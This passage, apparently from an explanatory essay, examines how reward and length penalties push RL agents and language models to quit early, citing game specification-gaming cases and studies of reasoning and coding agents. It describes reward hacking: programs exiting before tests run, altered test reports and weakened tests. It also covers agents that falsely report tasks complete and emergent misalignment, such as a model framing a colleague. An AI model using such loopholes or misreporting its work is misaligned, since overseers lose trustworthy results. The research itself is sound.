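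Clipping wouldn't fix the delivery robot either. All its rewards are negative, so clipping them at zero would give every policy a score of zero, and the robot would have no reason to quit or to deliver. Clipping helps only when doing the task well earns a positive total. Adding a constant is safer when the differences between bad steps matter.

### Games: ending, pausing and circling

Most of the well-known stories about agents that avoid their task come from games. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of the list that Krakovna and colleagues drew on, has 62 entries and gives an original source for each. Some agents in these stories end the game, some stop it from ending and some go round in circles, though many people cite the stories as if they all showed the same failure.

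ChinAI's *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, a newsletter issue based on a Chinese article, describes a simulated wolf that was supposed to catch sheep. The wolf earned 10 points for a catch, and lost 1 for hitting a rock and 0.1 for every second without a catch. After 20,000 rounds of training, it was running into a rock and dying, which stopped the time penalty.

The rewards seem to create a learning trap, because a wolf that hunts badly scores lower than one that dies at once. If we ignore the time it takes to reach the rock, dying scores −1, so catching a sheep scores higher whenever it takes less than 110 seconds. Suppose a wolf chases for 20 seconds, then either catches a sheep or runs into the rock. It has to catch one in more than about 18% of its attempts to score higher on average than by going straight to the rock. An untrained wolf might not manage that. One of the designers,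 who goes by Sdust, blamed too little training, and ChinAI reports that the wolf did learn to catch sheep with more training. Many Chinese internet users nevertheless took the story as a comment on overwork, in which giving up was the rational choice.

The other clear case is the room-navigation agent that Irpan heard about, which walked out of bounds to avoid further negative reward. It isn't on the list either, although Irpan is listed as the source of two other entries. Both agents faced continuing penalties and could easily end them.

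Only two entries on the list describe an agent ending its own run to avoid a loss. In Road Runner, according to the entry for Saunders and colleagues (2017), an agent killed itself at the end of level 1 to avoid losing in level 2. In the other entry, Salge and colleagues (2008) bred computer players for a strategy game by discarding many of the losers. Several players evolved ways to crash the game, because a crashed game produced no loser. These players avoided a single penalty at the end of the game, unlike the wolf, whose penalty grew with time.

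The list traces another well-known case to *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013), which presents a general method for playing Nintendo games automatically. In Bubble Bobble, Murphy's program deliberately died to get its character back to the starting point, then continued playing.

The same program paused Tetris indefinitely when it was about to lose. This also avoided a penalty, but by preventing the game from ending. It resembles the delivery robot that waits on a dry cell to postpone a penalty for failing. Penalizing each paused second would discourage pausing, but it could also make losing quickly the best option. Similarly, a reimplementation of the Go program AlphaGo, attributed in the list to Chew (2019), learned to pass forever when passing was allowed.

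Agents that go in circles, such as the Coast Runners boat, have the opposite incentive from the wolf. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the first report of the boat, describes it circling in a lagoon and timing its turns to hit three targets as they reappeared. The boat caught fire and rammed other boats, but on average it scored about 20% higher than human players. In Elevator Action, an agent that the list traces to Toromanoff and colleagues (2019) stayed on the first floor and repeatedly killed the same enemy for small rewards.

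Details change as people retell these cases, so the original report is worth checking. OpenAI rewarded the boat with the game's own score, which came from hitting targets along the route. Krakovna and colleagues call this a shaping reward, which implies that someone added it to help the boat finish, and Irpan describes checkpoints and power-ups. In the list, Randløv and Alstrøm's simulated cyclist circles its goal, but in Klassen's lecture it circles its starting point. None of these differences changes the direction of the incentive, but a similar error about whether a death ended the game would change whether the case counts as early termination.

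Even accurate stories can't show how common quitting is. People submit cases to the list through an online form, and its curator keeps those that look like clever exploits and leaves out solutions that are merely poor. The curator could easily judge a wolf stuck in a learning trap to be merely poor and leave it out. Ordinary failures are also much less likely to end up in any collection. Irpan once trained an agent ten times to balance a simple pendulum, with the same settings and no remaining bugs. Three runs failed because of their random seeds, and Irpan says this 30% failure rate "counts as working".

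## Evidence from language models that stop early

Language models also control how long their episodes last. A model writes text in small pieces called tokens, and reinforcement learning can treat each token as one action. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), an episode runs until the model writes a special end-of-text token or reaches a length limit. The reward typically comes once, at the end, and nearly all developers leave it undiscounted.

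Yang and colleagues call this a design challenge "absent from classic RL", because the length of a response depends on the model's policy. That seems overstated, since the delivery robot's policy also determines when its episode ends. But a language model can stop at any token.

A language model can stop early in several ways. A reasoning model, which writes out a chain of thought before it answers, can cut its reasoning short and give an answer. An agent that uses tools can submit unfinished work or abandon the task. A coding model can write a program that exits before the tests can check it, which ends the test run rather than the model's own episode.

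If a model is rewarded only for correct answers, a wrong answer scores zero at any length, so the model gains nothing by stopping early. Developers add length penalties because reasoning models often use thousands of tokens on questions that need far fewer. Token and step counts then become cost features, which the model can reduce by ending the episode sooner.

### Ways to penalise length

Yang and colleagues describe four methods, which represent the main forms of length penalty:

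- A *hard cut-off* gives zero reward to any response over a limit. The method ThinkPrune lowers the limit over successive rounds of training.
- A *soft overlong penalty* starts at a threshold and grows with the overrun, as in DAPO.
- A *target budget* appears in the prompt, and the reward depends partly on how well the model keeps to it, as in LCPO.
- An *adaptive multiplier* strengthens the penalty when responses run over a target length and weakens it when they are shorter, as in LEASH.

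Whether a length penalty encourages giving up depends on how it scores failed attempts. Under a hard cut-off, an overlong response scores 0, the same as a wrong answer, so the model can't gain by giving up. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) instead gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for an overlong one. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a hard problem and a 30% chance of running over the limit. Trying earns −0.1 on average, less than the 0 for a quick wrong answer. The −1 has a sensible purpose, which is to discourage the lengthy repetition seen in about 10% of responses in preliminary experiments.

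### When a wrong guess scores higher than an honest attempt

The simplest penalty charges for every token, whether or not the answer is correct. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, tested this version:

reward = c − 0.3 × (tokens used ÷ token limit)

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the limit is 10,000 tokens, and a model can either work on a hard problem for 8,000 tokens, with a 20% chance of success, or write a 500-token guess that is certain to be wrong. Their expected rewards are:

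- long attempt: 0.20 − 0.24 = −0.04
- wrong guess: 0 − 0.015 = −0.015

The guess scores higher, as it will whenever the long attempt has less than a 22.5% chance of success. If 0.3 is what the tokens are worth compared with a correct answer, giving up is the right decision. But developers usually choose the weight to make responses shorter, without intending to treat a 20% chance of a correct answer as worthless.

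The fault is harder to notice than the delivery robot's because this reward does include a term for completing the task. The penalty works as intended on easy problems and favours giving up only on hard ones.

If the penalty applies only to correct answers, the long attempt has an expected reward of 0.20 × (1 − 0.24), or 0.152, and the wrong guess gets 0. Any attempt with some chance of success is now better than an answer that is sure to be wrong. The model may still give up some accuracy, because a guess that is right 16% of the time has an expected reward of 0.158, which is higher than the long attempt's.

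Discounting would have a similar effect. With γ = 0.9999, a correct answer is worth about 0.95 after 500 tokens and 0.45 after 8,000, while a wrong answer is worth 0 at any length. Yang and colleagues say researchers have largely left this option unexplored.

### Penalties for successful attempts only

Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *FrogNano*, used a success-only penalty to train a small coding agent. If the agent completes a task successfully using n tokens, it earns

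- R = 1, if n ≤ N
- R = 1 − α ln(n/N), if n > N

N is the amount the agent can write without penalty, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The count covers everything the agent writes, including its reasoning and its commands to tools, but not what the tools return. A successful attempt that hits a limit on length, turns or time receives 0.5, and every failed attempt receives 0.

The logarithm makes the penalty grow slowly. With α = 0.1, each doubling of length beyond the allowance adds about 0.07 to the penalty. A large α would undo the protection. With α = 0.5, a success that used more than 7.4 times the allowance would score below a failure. A success that used more than 2.7 times the allowance would score below 0.5, so the agent could score higher by running into a limit.

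Training also skips any task on which all eight of the agent's attempts succeed or all eight fail, so the agent never learns from a set of attempts that differ only in length.

Kim and colleagues introduced the penalty in the third of five rounds of training because the agent's reasoning had been getting longer. They report that the penalty limited length without noticeably reducing performance. The agent solved 53.1% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, before the third round and 61.5% after the fifth. The agent also trained on new tasks in each round, so this increase doesn't isolate the penalty's effect.

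Stopping too soon accounted for 7% of the finished agent's failures, compared with 90.8% for faulty reasoning. In some of its longest failed attempts, the agent described its fix as incomplete and submitted it anyway. These figures don't show whether the penalty contributed to the early stopping, because they cover only the finished agent.

*SAAS* (2026) applies the same idea to an agent that answers questions by searching. It penalizes searches only when the answer is completely correct. If a question can't be answered without searching, it penalizes only the searches beyond the smallest number used in any correct attempt. An agent trained this way can't improve its score by skipping a search it needs and giving a wrong answer.

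### What length penalties did in training

Lee and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that a length penalty can make a model answer too soon. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, on math problems for up to 1,200 steps with different reward functions. The table gives results on MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems.

| Reward | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.8% | 5,553 |
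| Correctness only | 88.8% | 4,091 |
| Penalty on all answers, step 400 | 86.8% | 3,279 |
| Penalty on all answers, step 1,200 | 68.0% | 561 |
| Brevity bonus for correct answers, run 1 | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| Brevity bonus for correct answers, run 2 | 59.6% | 591 |
| Adaptive bonus for correct answers | 88.4% | 2,134 |

The penalty on all answers worked well for the first 400 steps, cutting length by 41% while accuracy fell by 2 points. By step 1,200 the model had almost stopped reasoning. On AIME 2025, a harder set of competition problems, its accuracy fell from 30% to zero.

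Giving up wasn't necessarily the best policy under this reward. The untrained model averaged 13,298 tokens per problem on AIME, so the token limit in that evaluation was at least that high. If training used a limit that high, the final model's reward on MATH-500 was about 0.13 lower than that of the model from step 400. The collapse would then mostly be a case of training getting stuck in a worse policy than one it had already found, though giving up may still have been optimal on the hardest problems.

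The training method helps explain how this could happen. GRPO, which also trained the grid-world models described earlier, divides each answer's distance from the group's average reward by the group's standard deviation. If a group consists of two wrong answers, the shorter one gets a score of +1 and the longer one −1, whether their lengths differ by one token or a thousand. A tiny penalty can therefore have a large effect on questions the model always gets wrong.

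Lee and colleagues conclude that penalising wrong answers is the main cause of collapse, but this is less certain than the collapse itself. They cite three runs with smaller penalties on wrong answers, all of which collapsed. However, their formula for these runs subtracts more from short wrong answers than from long ones, which should have encouraged longer wrong answers. One of the two runs with no such penalty also collapsed.

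Their adaptive bonus compares length with a budget based on the model's recent correct answers, and it shrinks when accuracy drops. The bonus left overall accuracy almost unchanged, but accuracy on the hardest fifth of difficulty levels fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. They tested only one small model with few random seeds.

*Learning When to Stop* (2025) also suggests that restricting the penalty to correct answers isn't always enough. It compared correct answers only with each other and centred the penalties on zero, so that a group's total reward could rise only if more of its answers were correct. The model still sometimes gave up accuracy for shorter reasoning. The paper therefore applied the penalty only when enough of the group's answers were correct, and rewarded longer reasoning otherwise.

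The amount of reasoning a model can safely drop depends on the problem. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model could lose 90% of its reasoning on simple arithmetic problems and still answer correctly. But accuracy "collapses sharply" once responses are shorter than the model can manage. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) reports that simply adding a length penalty to a correctness reward often harms performance.

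Developers already take precautions against this. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes one method that turns off the length penalty when accuracy drops and another that limits the reward for shortening to prevent an early "length collapse".

There is much less direct evidence that step penalties make language-model agents abandon longer tasks. The grid-world models that walked into the water are one case, but those tasks lasted at most 50 steps. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties on tool use early in training may produce agents that avoid tools altogether. The warning is plausible, since an untrained agent has had little chance to learn when a tool helps, but it is not a measured result.

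### Shorter reasoning without a length penalty

A model may also reason for too long, in which case stopping earlier can improve its answers. Jayabahu and Adeleke studied this in a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in *The Halt Vector* (2026). They estimate that stopping at the best moment would have raised accuracy on their development problems from 66.4% to 82.3%. Further reasoning turned a correct answer into a wrong one on 21.0% of problems and did the reverse on only 5.1%.

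To find out when the model could have stopped, the researchers interrupted its reasoning at different points and forced it to answer. They treated the earliest point that produced the correct answer as the end of the necessary reasoning. They then compared the model's internal activity before and after it settled on an answer. From the difference they got a direction, called the halt vector, which they could add to the model's activity to make it stop sooner.

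Adding this direction indiscriminately made the model stop too early. At one setting, it wrote 31% less and its accuracy fell from 72% to about 56%. Jayabahu and Adeleke therefore trained the model to reproduce the effect mainly after the point where it could already answer correctly. They trained it on 24 problems without reinforcement learning, then tested it on new ones.

| Test set | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in reasoning length |
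|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out problems with room to shorten | 84.5% | 83.5% | −24% |
| AMC | 81.3% | 82.2% | −24% |
| AIME 2024 | 51.2% | 49.2% | −24% |
| AIME 2025 | 35.8% | 38.5% | −22% |
| MATH-500 | 93.4% | 93.0% | −20% |

The model lost at most 2 points of accuracy on any set, which is within the variation between training runs. It also finished its responses more often. On the two AIME sets, the share that hit the 16,000-token limit fell from 31–38% to 6–9%.

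Stronger settings still traded accuracy for less reasoning. Accuracy on the 24 training problems was 81.2% before training. The weakest setting cut reasoning by 11% and raised accuracy to 83.3%, while the strongest cut reasoning by 31% and lowered accuracy to 74.0%. The sample is too small to show where accuracy begins to fall.

Jayabahu and Adeleke also tried ordinary length penalties. On AMC, a single penalty for all problems shortened reasoning by 5.9% and lowered accuracy by 1 point. It mainly shortened the longest responses, and the median response became longer. They argue that one reward for a 5,000-token response gives the model too little information about where to stop. Their own training method provides this information but requires a known correct answer for every training problem. They don't claim to beat a well-tuned length penalty, and they tested only one model.

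### When an agent should give up

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested whether language models can recognise attempts that will fail however long they continue. They recorded agents solving puzzles, searching for information, fixing software and managing a simulated warehouse. They then replayed each record, stopping at every turn to ask the model either to estimate the remaining cost or to declare success impossible.

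Lin and colleagues calculated what would have happened if each attempt had ended at the first "impossible". Stopping there would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed attempts and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

| Model | Tokens saved on failed attempts | Failed attempts stopped | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64.1% | 124 of 215 | 6.6% |
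| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.7% | 123 of 221 | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.6% | 101 of 183 | 3.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 38.8% | 140 of 306 | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.2% | 62 of 169 | 2.2% |

The false-alarm column gives the share of "impossible" judgements among all the points tested in attempts that went on to succeed.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much each success matters. Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of attempts and uses the same number of tokens on each. If stopping early halves the tokens used on attempts that would have failed anyway, but lowers the success rate by 3 percentage points, the agent needs about 16% fewer tokens per success. That saving is useful for routine searches, but not worthwhile if each lost success is a missed diagnosis.

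The models in this test tended to persist rather than quit. On failed attempts, they still rated success as possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. However, the experiment didn't reward them for answering "impossible".

When Lin and colleagues trained a smaller model to make these estimates by reinforcement learning alone, it either answered "impossible" every time or wrote answers in an invalid format. Showing the model worked examples first prevented this. The model only judged recorded attempts, but an agent that always answered "impossible" and stopped on that basis would never finish a task.

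An outside program can instead decide when to stop a run. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, predict failure from a model's internal activity, beginning with its first round of interaction. The user chooses what share of the runs that would succeed must be kept, and the method sets its thresholds to meet that target. At a target of 90%, it saved 1.5 to 8.8 times as much computation as the best method with a single checkpoint, but up to about one in ten runs that would have succeeded could be lost.

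Some signals are better than others for early prediction. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tested common measures of a model's uncertainty on long research tasks and found that they were of limited use before the end, partly because agents often abandon one line of search and start another.

A fixed limit is simpler and requires no prediction. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) estimates that search agents would keep 86% to 92% of their accuracy if they stopped after 20 searches, and at least 97% if they stopped after 40. The estimate assumes that an agent forced to stop would give the answer it eventually gave, so the real losses could be larger.

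### How to tell a justified stop from gaming

*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines premature termination as stopping before the required end conditions are met. This definition can be used to identify unfinished work, but not to judge whether stopping was a mistake. *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (2026) gives the example of an agent told to click a red button when every visible button is blue. The agent should end the task, because clicking a different button would only hide the problem.

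Whether an agent stopped at the right time depends on what would have happened if it had continued. In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) build training examples from this comparison. In their medical task, a model decides when a simulated doctor has asked a patient enough questions. They look for a question whose answer raises the success rate of the final diagnosis by at least 50%, and label the point after it "terminate". They replace that question with a less useful one, so that the success rate falls below 30%, and label the new version "continue". The two conversations are otherwise the same, so the model can't learn to stop just because a conversation is long.

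The same comparison can test an agent that has already stopped. If copies of the agent often succeed when they resume from that point, it stopped too soon. Stopping too soon isn't necessarily reward gaming, because the agent may have misjudged its progress. To find out whether a penalty is responsible, a developer could train otherwise identical agents with and without the penalty and compare how often they quit on tasks they could have finished.

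*BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that act on behalf of patients in long administrative cases. Most incomplete attempts ended because the agent stopped, not because it ran out of actions. Only 3% of these early stops came before the agent had done any work. Of 717 final summaries that clearly claimed the case was complete, 233 (32%) came from attempts that hadn't achieved every required outcome.

An agent that falsely claims to have finished hides its failure, so the user doesn't know to try something else. But a false claim doesn't show that a penalty caused the agent to stop. *BABA-Bench* attributes most of the unfinished cases to agents that didn't find the route to a solution, and those agents may have believed they had finished.

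A developer can also require evidence before an agent may stop. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) started agents from partly finished tasks that they could still complete. Under an ordinary controller, they stopped without adequate evidence of completion in 40 of 66 attempts. When the controller required evidence, this never happened. The paper reports that this improvement has drawbacks. A strict rule could also keep an agent working on an impossible task, unless the rule also accepts evidence that the task is impossible.

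### Programs that end before their tests

In some coding tasks, a model can get full reward by making its program end early. Automated tests normally run the program and report an error if a result is wrong. If the program exits normally before its results are checked, no test fails, and a poorly designed checker counts that as a pass.

The delivery robot leaves early to stop accumulating penalties and gets no credit for a delivery, whereas the coding model gets the full reward for completion because the checker treats the absence of failure as success. A larger completion bonus would fix the robot's incentive but give the coding model more reason to stop early. The checker should instead require a record that every test ran and passed, stored where the program can't change it.

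In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied what happens when models learn such tricks. Their models learned to cheat on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training environments, then behaved badly in unrelated tests, an effect researchers call *emergent misalignment*.

In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the result with openly available models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, they trained four models on programming problems with three built-in loopholes. A model could end the program early, make its answer count as equal to anything, or alter the test report.

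The reward was 4 for passing the tests and 1 for using the right format, with no penalty for length. The problems were so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model, solved only about 5% of them. A model with that success rate would average 1.2 by working honestly but could get 5 every time by using a loophole.

In one version, the prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them. All four models learned to use them anyway under most training settings. In another version, the models' only source of information about the loopholes was a set of about 70,000 invented documents. Both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

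The wider misbehaviour was less consistent than the cheating. In the version with invented documents, one Olmo model tried to frame a colleague in 65% of the relevant tests, but on the other three kinds of test it gave misaligned answers only 2.5% to 5.5% of the time. Its reported average of 12.8% appears to be the sum of the four rates divided by six, perhaps because two discarded tests were counted as zero. Dividing by four gives about 19%.

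Golechha and colleagues also found that the invented documents made two of their models more misaligned before any reinforcement learning, whereas MacDiarmid and colleagues found no such effect. Some of the later misbehaviour may therefore have come from training on documents about cheating rather than from cheating during reinforcement learning. When Golechha and colleagues penalised a model for drifting too far from its starting point, it still learned to cheat, but its written reasoning more often described an honest attempt to solve the problem.

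They suggest the result may be weaker because their models were too small, or because the models memorised three specific tricks without learning a general habit of cheating. They also point to their stricter grading, which they used because the original tests sometimes counted confused answers as misaligned. Since all three loopholes were available together, the experiment can't show whether ending a program early has different consequences from the other two.

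Blocking a loophole doesn't necessarily stop a model from trying it. Kim and colleagues found that their coding agent tried to cheat in about 2.5% of its attempts, most often by weakening the tests. The cheating never succeeded, because the system restored the original tests before grading. The 2.5% figure covers every kind of cheating, so the rate of early program exit alone must be lower.
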